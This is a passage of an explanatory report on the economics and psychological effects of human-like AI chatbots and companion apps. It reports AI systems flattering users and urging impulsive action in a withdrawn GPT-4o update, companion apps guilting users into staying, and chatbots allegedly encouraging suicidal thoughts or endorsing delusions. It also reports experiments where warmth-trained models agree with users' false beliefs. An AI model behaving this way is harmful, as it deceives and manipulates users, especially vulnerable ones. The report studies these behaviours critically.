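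Brynjolfsson is writing about human-like abilities, which don't always require a human-like manner. A program can replace an invoicing clerk without expressing sympathy, for example. The manner matters when the job is dealing with people, as it is for receptionists, tutors and call-centre staff. An employer who replaces one of these workers and saves, say, $3,000 a month in wages gains as much as a companion app collects from 300 subscribers paying $10 a month. The review by Howcroft and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can already communicate in a human-like manner, at least in writing.

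### How ratings and product tests make a model warmer

A model can become more human-like even if nobody at the company has any of these motives. Preference training rewards whatever raters choose, and a company can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Product tests have a similar effect. A company typically gives a new version to a random group of users, compares them with people on the old version, and releases the new version if more of its users come back.

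As an invented example, suppose a slightly warmer version raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 50.5%. With a million users in each group, that difference would be about seven times its standard error. The company could be confident that the improvement was real and adopt the new version without learning that warmth caused it. It also wouldn't learn from the test that some users had come back instead of phoning a friend.

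OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and the updated model turned out to be markedly sycophantic. The company explained a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

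Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the usual evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". None of the checks before release had measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

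This is OpenAI's own early explanation, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also has an interest in presenting the episode as an accident. The account is still credible, partly because it includes the embarrassing admission that OpenAI overruled its own testers. The episode also suggests that flattery benefits a company only up to a point. Users liked the update in a short test, but the wider reaction was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A milder version might have lasted much longer because fewer people would have noticed.

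### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people leaving. For the audit that Freire and colleagues cite, De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Flourish sent no manipulative messages, but the other five apps responded with an emotional appeal about 37% of the time. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika and 59% for PolyBuzz. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others offered a secret or a selfie as a reason to stay. A few described the character physically holding the user back.

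The researchers then tested such messages on about 3,300 American adults in a series of experiments. The most effective ones raised people's activity after saying goodbye to as much as 14 times the level that followed an ordinary reply. That level was low, because most people who got an ordinary goodbye back simply left. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or out of anger at the attempt to keep them, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed out of enjoyment. In the final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would give up the app and criticise it to others, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect.

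People who say they will leave an app may not do so, and these were single chats with people who had no long relationship to lose. If they do leave, though, the tactic could cost a company money without anyone there noticing, because extra messages show up in the figures on the same day, while a cancellation may come weeks later and have many possible causes. The study also does not establish that companies wrote these appeals on purpose. Human writing contains many reluctant goodbyes, so a model trained on it could learn to produce them, and training it towards longer chats would favour them.

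### What an attached user is worth

Companies often estimate what a subscriber will bring in over time with a simple formula:

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

The margin is the price minus the cost of serving that user. Dividing by churn works because, if 8% of users leave each month, the average user stays for 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 months. The figures below are invented as an example.

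| | Light user | Attached user |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $10 | $10 |
| Monthly cost of serving the user | $2 | $8 |
| Monthly margin | $8 | $2 |
| Monthly churn | 8% | 4% |
| Average stay | 12.5 months | 25 months |
| Lifetime value | $100 | $50 |

The attached user stays twice as long but is worth half as much, because the cost of long conversations uses up most of the subscription fee. This user would have to stay for more than four years on average to be worth $100. A guilt-inducing farewell looks like a poor investment here too. If it raised this user's churn from 4% to 5%, lifetime value would fall to $40, even before counting the cost of the extra messages.

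These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the cost of serving each user halved, the light user would be worth $112.50 and the attached user $150. At the original cost, charging the attached user $15 would raise that user's value to $175. With advertising, the company gains from an extra hour of chat whenever the advertisements earn more than the computing costs.

A flat fee and expensive computing discourage a company from cultivating attachment, but users should not rely on this for protection, because computing costs can fall. According to *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an analysis by the investment-research firm Sacra, Character.AI halved its cost per token (roughly, per word of text) with a single improvement in January 2026.

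### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the filing revealed figures that private companies don't usually disclose. According to Rijo's account of Adams's declaration, the app has about 12 million monthly users. In August 2026 it took in about $5.3 million ($2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising), and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

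Revenue had been rising and computing costs falling. The computing costs below come from the declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The revenue figure for July 2025 is a twelfth of the annual rate in PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

| Period | Computing cost per month | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
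| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million, subscriptions only (January) |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million (July) |
| January to August 2026 | About $7 million | $5.3 million (August) |

Even in its best month, the company earned about 44 cents per user, while computing cost it an average of about 58 cents per user per month over the year. If all 12 million users averaged two hours a day, it earned roughly 0.7 cents per hour of conversation and spent about 1 cent on computing. If that average covers only the most active users, both hourly figures would be higher, but computing would still cost more than the company earned.

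Very few users paid. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month in 2025, and at that price monthly revenue of $2.8 million would represent about 280,000 subscribers, or just over 2% of its users. Spending two hours a day on Character.AI evidently did not lead most users to subscribe.

The company would probably have lost money even if computing had been free, because its monthly loss was larger than its average computing bill. Salaries and benefits cost about another $2.5 million a month. Adams wrote that the company had moved to cheaper chips and was adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that these cost cuts made the app worse and still did not save it. Switching to a cheaper model is particularly risky for an app that sells a relationship, because users may feel that their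 companion has changed.

Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families over teenagers' deaths and other harm. By January 2026, it and Google had agreed in principle to settle several of these cases (Fortune, 2026). The direct cost is unclear, and insurers reimbursed some of the settlements, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). The indirect costs may have been greater. According to the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared away investors, whose money the unprofitable company needed to survive. Under the same pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Its monthly users fell from 20 million in February 2025 to about 12 million by the time of the declaration. The ban probably explains part of that fall,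 but the declaration does not give the date of its count.

According to Koebler, the company accepts that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. Those costs were also related to the product. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, described in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, alleges that the app's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to harm. The human-like design that attracted users was therefore also a source of legal risk. A human-like app with better safeguards, sold only to adults, might face much less of it.

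On 2 December the company published the result of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the app running and preserve adult users' accounts and chats.

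The winning bid for the platform is about half a year's revenue at the August rate. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023, which PYMNTS calculated in 2025 was 33 times its revenue at the time. Some of the drop reflects the circumstances of the sale, since most of the staff had already accepted jobs at Disney and a buyer could expect close attention from regulators. Still, the total value of the winning bid was more than three times the opening offer of $10 million in cash, so at least two bidders thought they could profit from the app.

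Futurism reports that Google had already rehired Character.AI's two founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. That is about fifty times what the auction raised, which suggests that the expertise needed to build a human-like product can be worth far more than the product itself.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can have millions of devoted users and still not make a profit, so long sessions are not proof of commercial success. But one bankruptcy cannot show that human-like AI loses money in general. Character.AI gave most of its product away, had an unusually young audience and carried heavy costs from its early years. Nobody ran a plainer version of the app for comparison, and such a version might have failed sooner, because people came for the characters.

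Other companion apps may earn more relative to their costs. According to PYMNTS, companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over twelve times what they earned in the same months of 2023. Sacra estimates that Chai reached annual revenue of about $40 million with more than 10 million users, helped by smaller models that cost less to run. That is about 33 cents per user per month, less than Character.AI was earning in August 2026, so any advantage Chai has must come from spending less. Replika has far fewer users but earns more from each, mainly through subscriptions. None of these figures measures profit, and an app can lose money faster as it grows.

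Whether an app relies on subscriptions or advertising may matter more for users than whether it is profitable. Kuyda argues that subscriptions keep Replika's interests close to its users'. The illustration gives this some support, because a company that charges a flat fee gains nothing from a fourth hour of chat. Character.AI has moved toward advertising. Its monthly ad revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, to almost half its income, which increased its incentive to keep people in the app.

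General assistants have similar costs but more ways to cover them. According to Contrary Research, 97% of consumer AI use is unpaid, so Character.AI's tiny share of paying users was close to normal. But the companies behind general assistants also sell to businesses. In remarks that Bot Mutiny summarises, Koebler argues that many AI companies face the costs that sank Character.AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising. ChatGPT's survival and a companion app's failure are therefore both weak evidence about whether a human-like manner pays.

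Developers of general assistants may have the stronger reason to make their products somewhat human-like. The typical user asks a few questions and leaves, and a friendly sentence adds very little to the cost of an answer. If that friendliness cut the light user's churn in the illustration from 8% to 7.5%, lifetime value would rise from $100 to about $107, a large gain across tens of millions of subscribers. The gain could disappear if warmth also lengthened conversations, as it did slightly in the ten-country experiment, where users sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot. To find out, a company would have to give two groups of subscribers otherwise identical assistants, one warmer than the other, and compare cancellations and computing costs over a year. The large developers have the users and data to do this but have not published such a comparison.

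## Do people become attached, and who is harmed?

About 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. Among adults under 30, the shares are 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults in Britain a broader question: whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used dedicated companion apps.

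In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is lower than the survey figures but compatible with them, because someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month may ask it for recipes and spreadsheet formulas every day.

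Estimates for teenagers seem to conflict. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used AI companions and 52% use them at least a few times a month. The accompanying announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), calls this mainstream behaviour. But in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, based on a survey in autumn 2025, only 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

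Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys define using a companion. Common Sense Media told teenagers that it could include role-playing with a character from a favourite game, which many would do for fun. The two surveys agree on how many teenagers use companions for emotional support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers, the same number as in the Common Sense survey, in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

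Younger children confide in AI too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% have discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% do so at least weekly. But only 5% of all the children would go to a chatbot first with such a problem, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

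Surveys cannot show what these conversations do to people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran one of the first long experiments on the question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of topic: personal (such as what the person was grateful for), impersonal (such as how history shaped technology) or whatever the person liked.

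The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being without the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life). The table gives coefficients for three of them, adjusted for participants' starting scores, age and gender. The first three rows are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
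|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomised groups are tiny on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5. Voice was associated with slightly less dependence than text, contrary to the common worry that more human-like features, such as a voice, make people more dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because people reading text can imagine whatever speaker suits them.

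However, adjusting for time spent may make the voices look better than they are. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, so the voices seem to have led people to talk for longer. If longer use causes dependence, the adjustment removes one of the ways a voice could do harm. The voices' advantages also faded among people who used them most.

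The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer because they were lonely, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove that effect. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest average was 28, far below the two hours a day that active Character.AI users spend.

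Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a holiday or a change of season could have caused both.

### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues randomised how relationship-seeking an AI model was, the feature that critics of human-like AI worry about most. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers added or subtracted different amounts to produce five versions, from −1 (the coldest)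 to +1 (the most relationship-seeking), with the ordinary model at 0.

The 2,028 British adults in the survey then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. About 89% finished. The next table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

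| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
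| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, these differences are good evidence that relationship-seeking causes attachment, at least as the researchers measured it. It did not make people measurably better or worse off. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average effect in either direction is unlikely. This counts against defenders who expect a warm companion to relieve loneliness over time, and equally against critics who expect attachment to harm the average user within a month. However, both versions were AI, so the result does not compare having a companion with having none.

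In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week for everyone, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which separates *liking* something from *wanting* it. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one adds one person to this group, or one for every 11 people if the conversations are also emotional.

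These last figures need caution because sorting people by whether two noisy scores rose or fell will put some of them in the "dependency" group by chance. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and being sad that something is ending is very different from being unable to stop using it. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the 23% itself, since chance should affect all the versions about equally.

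Attachment and appeal both peaked when the model's relationship-seeking was set to +0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the same scale, and models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023. A developer who kept adjusting a model towards what people enjoy in a first conversation would therefore end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

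The trial is also relevant to Suleyman's worry about AI that seems conscious. Using a relationship-seeking model for a month raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about five points on a 100-point scale, although most still did not believe it. A single conversation had no detectable effect.

### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 Americans to stop using AI assistants. The participants all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The opposite experiment, assigning people to hours of daily AI companionship, would be hard to justify ethically.

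The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the longer block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering, so a difference in who dropped out could account for part of it. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected.

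If the effect is real, attachment probably has little to do with it. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group described asking a friend or colleague something they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. A chatbot with no personality could displace those small exchanges just as well. The benefit was also no larger for people who normally spent more time on AI each day, which counts against hours of use being what matters. It was larger, however, for people who had held an account for longer.

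*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, who are more likely to be attached, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had been most involved with their chatbots tended to stay involved. Those still heavily involved reported lower well-being, largely because they spent less time with other people in person. The researchers took this as a sign that companions displace human contact.

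This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so a user might have lost touch with friends before turning to Character.AI. The link is also very small. A person one standard deviation above average in involvement at the start would be only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later by this route. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the follow-up survey, and they could include both the people who were harmed most and those who got bored and left.

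### The dispute over "attachment"

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by asking people how sad they felt when conversations ended. Psychologists usually define attachment more strictly. In attachment theory, which began with studies of infants and their parents, a person is attached to a particular figure if they seek that figure out when distressed, take comfort from them, miss them when apart, and get enough security from them to go out and do other things.

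*Hyper Attachment* argues that AI companions can fill this role. Part of its case is that users go to them for comfort, which attachment researchers call using someone as a "safe haven", and it cites the short-term relief of loneliness as support. But comfort alone is weak evidence of attachment, because a favourite television series can also comfort a lonely person, and few psychologists would say that person is attached to it.

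A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the research so far does not prove true attachment or addiction. Questionnaires about closeness or sadness are not enough to prove either. To prove attachment, researchers would have to show that a user needs one particular companion and that an equally pleasant replacement would not do. To prove addiction, they would have to show that people lose control of their use and continue despite serious harm.

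The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Laestadius and colleagues, who analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health written by Replika users between 2017 and 2021. They found emotional dependence that resembled dependence on another person and harmed some users' mental health. Unlike compulsive gamers, users felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own, which they had a duty to look after. This is the false responsibility that Akbulut and colleagues warned about. Only a human-like product is likely to cause this harm, because people don't feel guilty about neglecting ordinary software.

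The posts can't show how common this dependence is, because they come from a forum for enthusiasts and the researchers deliberately picked ones that discussed mental health. They also describe a much simpler Replika than today's. But they establish that such dependence occurs. The review's conclusion doesn't contradict that, because dependence can make someone's life worse without meeting the definition of attachment or addiction.

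People can also become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as normal. After five weeks the first group reported more attachment to the chatbot, but neither group reported more dependence on it. This is one reason not to treat every bond as the start of a problem. Another is that even heavy use may be deliberate and under control, a point Suh and colleagues take from earlier research on technology use. A person is emotionally dependent only if they find it hard to cut down and their chatbot use crowds out other support.

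### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Average results from thousands of paid volunteers are weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a teenager in crisis. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the app's characters and that the company had designed its product to cause such dependence. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes multiple lawsuits from families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app.

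Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several cases, including Garcia's. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. That would normally pause any private lawsuits still open against it, because US law halts most claims against a bankrupt company while the court deals with its debts.

OpenAI faces similar claims about a general assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in California the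 same month, four of them over deaths. The complaints and OpenAI's response are the parties' own accounts, not findings of fact.

These teenagers almost certainly confided in chatbots, since the complaints quote their conversations. Establishing that a chatbot caused a death is much harder, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can observe what the same teenager would have done without the app. The same difficulty applies to the Replika users who said the app had helped prevent their suicide, so anyone who accepts one kind of testimony as proof should accept the other. A company can be at fault without being the main cause, for instance if its product responded to a child in obvious danger by continuing a role-play.

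Such conversations are a small share of use but numerous in total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 150,000 of every 100 million, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many would have been suicidal anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT. But it does mean that how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis matters a great deal, whether or not the company meant it to be a confidant.

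### Delusions formed in long chats

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Since then journalists have described people who became convinced over long conversations that ChatGPT was channelling spirits or had revealed a conspiracy to them. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis". It is not a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists dislike the name because most reported cases involve only delusions, whereas psychosis can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking.

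The suspected mechanism is that the chatbot keeps agreeing. A user suggests that a run of coincidences means something, and the chatbot calls the idea interesting and adds details. The user returns with a stronger version, and the earlier messages, which are still part of the model's input, make a sceptical reply less likely. A friend would at some point look worried or change the subject. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant character, which is another reason to distrust long emotional chats.

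The clinical evidence is limited. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. More than 60% of the members of the Human Line Project, a support group, also had no history of mental illness, but they chose to join, so they may not be typical.

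None of this shows that chatbots have made psychosis more common. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop it for the first time in a given year, whatever technology they use. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be 25,000 people, and many of them would talk to the chatbot about their delusions. Similarly, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania, but this doesn't show how many would have had those signs without chatbots. To find out whether chatbots add cases, researchers would have to compare rates of new psychosis in heavy users and in similar people who use them little. Even without that comparison, it seems likely that a chatbot can make a delusion worse by endorsing it, which is reason enough to train models not to do so.

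### Who is most at risk, and from what

People who are already lonely or unhappy stand out most consistently. In the Common Sense survey of 2026, 16% of the least happy children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before any person, compared with 2% of the happiest. Common Sense Media notes that AI use may not have caused the unhappiness. Whichever came first, a chatbot that handles these conversations badly will do most of its harm to children with the fewest people to correct it. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had used companion apps before it began ended up more dependent on ChatGPT. So did those who trusted it more, although the researchers measured trust only at the end, when dependence could already have affected it.

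Talking to AI about emotional problems looks riskier than asking it for information, though the evidence is mixed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to emotional topics came to rely on the AI 8.6 points more than those assigned to politics, and finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own topics. But that is a different comparison, and their prompts were gentle exercises in reflection, unlike the problems people bring to a chatbot on their own.

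Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 people from the 2024 experiment again a year later. Those who had been keenest to use AI, for whatever reason, had more trouble controlling their use. This trouble was more closely associated with using AI for emotional purposes than with using it often. The questionnaire may partly explain the link to emotional use, because their measure was based on a scale that counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. They also measured problematic use only once, so it may have begun before the motives that seemed to predict it.

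Randomised evidence suggests that, among design features, relationship-seeking and constant agreement matter more than voice or memory. Memory had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, even though participants clearly noticed it. However, the trial's four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They either discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or used no chatbot. The chatbots had identical instructions on tone, so they differed only in how they treated the user's opinions. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two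 groups spent about as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them. But people with the affirming chatbot felt only 0.13 points better understood by other people than by the AI, against 0.56 for those with the neutral one. The researchers' analysis suggests that this narrower gap explains part of the lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 55% of people who tried all three chatbots chose to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

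A company could therefore keep a friendly tone and drop the automatic agreement, though it might lose some users. There is also some evidence that a companion can be good for people if its makers design it to be. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, the app that sent no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit. Over the term, loneliness fell faster among students who received the app than among those who did not. The trial compared Flourish with no app, so it doesn't show whether a plainer program offering the same exercises would have worked as well.

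## Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

A company can keep a chatbot's friendly tone and drop its automatic agreement only if training can separate the two. That may be difficult because people who want to seem kind often soften bad news or tell white lies, and a model that learns warmth from human writing could pick up those habits too. Two research teams published tests of this in 2026. One concluded that training for warmth makes models less accurate, and the other concluded that most of the inaccuracy blamed on warmth has a different cause.

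### How the warm models were made

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study in Nature, started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. The researchers sorted these into six kinds, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, and sampled equally from each to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then told GPT-4o to make every reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts, and compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals as a check.

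They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. (The "8b" means 8 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.) For the main tests they used the version of each model trained on the conversations twice, because further training added little warmth. Human raters found the new replies warmer than the old ones. The new replies also scored as warmer on an automatic measure related to HumT, which compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" and "The stranger said".

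The original and warm versions then answered four sets of questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. Disinfo has prompts that invite the model to promote conspiracy theories and other falsehoods. The researchers used all 125 Disinfo prompts and 500 questions from each of the other sets.

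### Extra errors per 1,000 questions

On plain questions, training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Relative to those rates, errors rose by an average of 60% across the four tasks.

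Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same questions with an extra sentence from the user, such as a remark about feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more mistakes the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user adds | Rise in error rate (percentage points) | Extra errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 | 74 |
| Sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
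| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 | 52 |
| A false belief | 11 | 110 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 | 121 |

Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference to the gap. The result for admiration doesn't fit well with the idea that warm models simply try harder to please, since one might expect such a model to agree with a user who praises it. The result for sadness fits better with the researchers' explanation that people find it hard to contradict someone who is struggling, and that human writing reflects this.

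Warm models made 110 extra errors per 1,000 questions when the user suggested a wrong answer, and about 70 extra errors when the user suggested nothing. Their greater willingness to go along with the user therefore accounts for only about 40 of the 110. Those 40 are still a real increase in sycophancy, and they are the part that matters most to someone who confides a mistaken belief about their health.

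The paper's abstract gives a much higher range, 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems to describe particular models on particular tasks, especially when the user is upset or mistaken. The average loss on ordinary questions is 7.43 points, and it rises only to 12.1 when the user expresses both a false belief and an emotion. Judging from the paper's charts, losses reached roughly 6 points for GPT-4o and 25 for Qwen-32b. The 7.43-point average is the better measure of what warm training typically did, though the higher range is useful for judging the worst cases.

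### The cold control

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so a drop in accuracy after warmth training does not by itself show that warmth was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. If fine-tuning on these conversations were the problem, the cold models should have got worse too, but their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

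Other checks support the same conclusion. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. When the researchers instructed the original models to be warm instead of training them, accuracy often fell too, though by less and not as consistently.

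This is good evidence that warm and cold training have different effects. It is weaker evidence that warmth reduces accuracy, because the cold replies also differed in other ways. Training a model to be direct and concise might improve its answers, which would explain part of the gap between warm and cold. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They also had to train the cold version of GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because the cold training was unstable, so that comparison is less well controlled than the other two.

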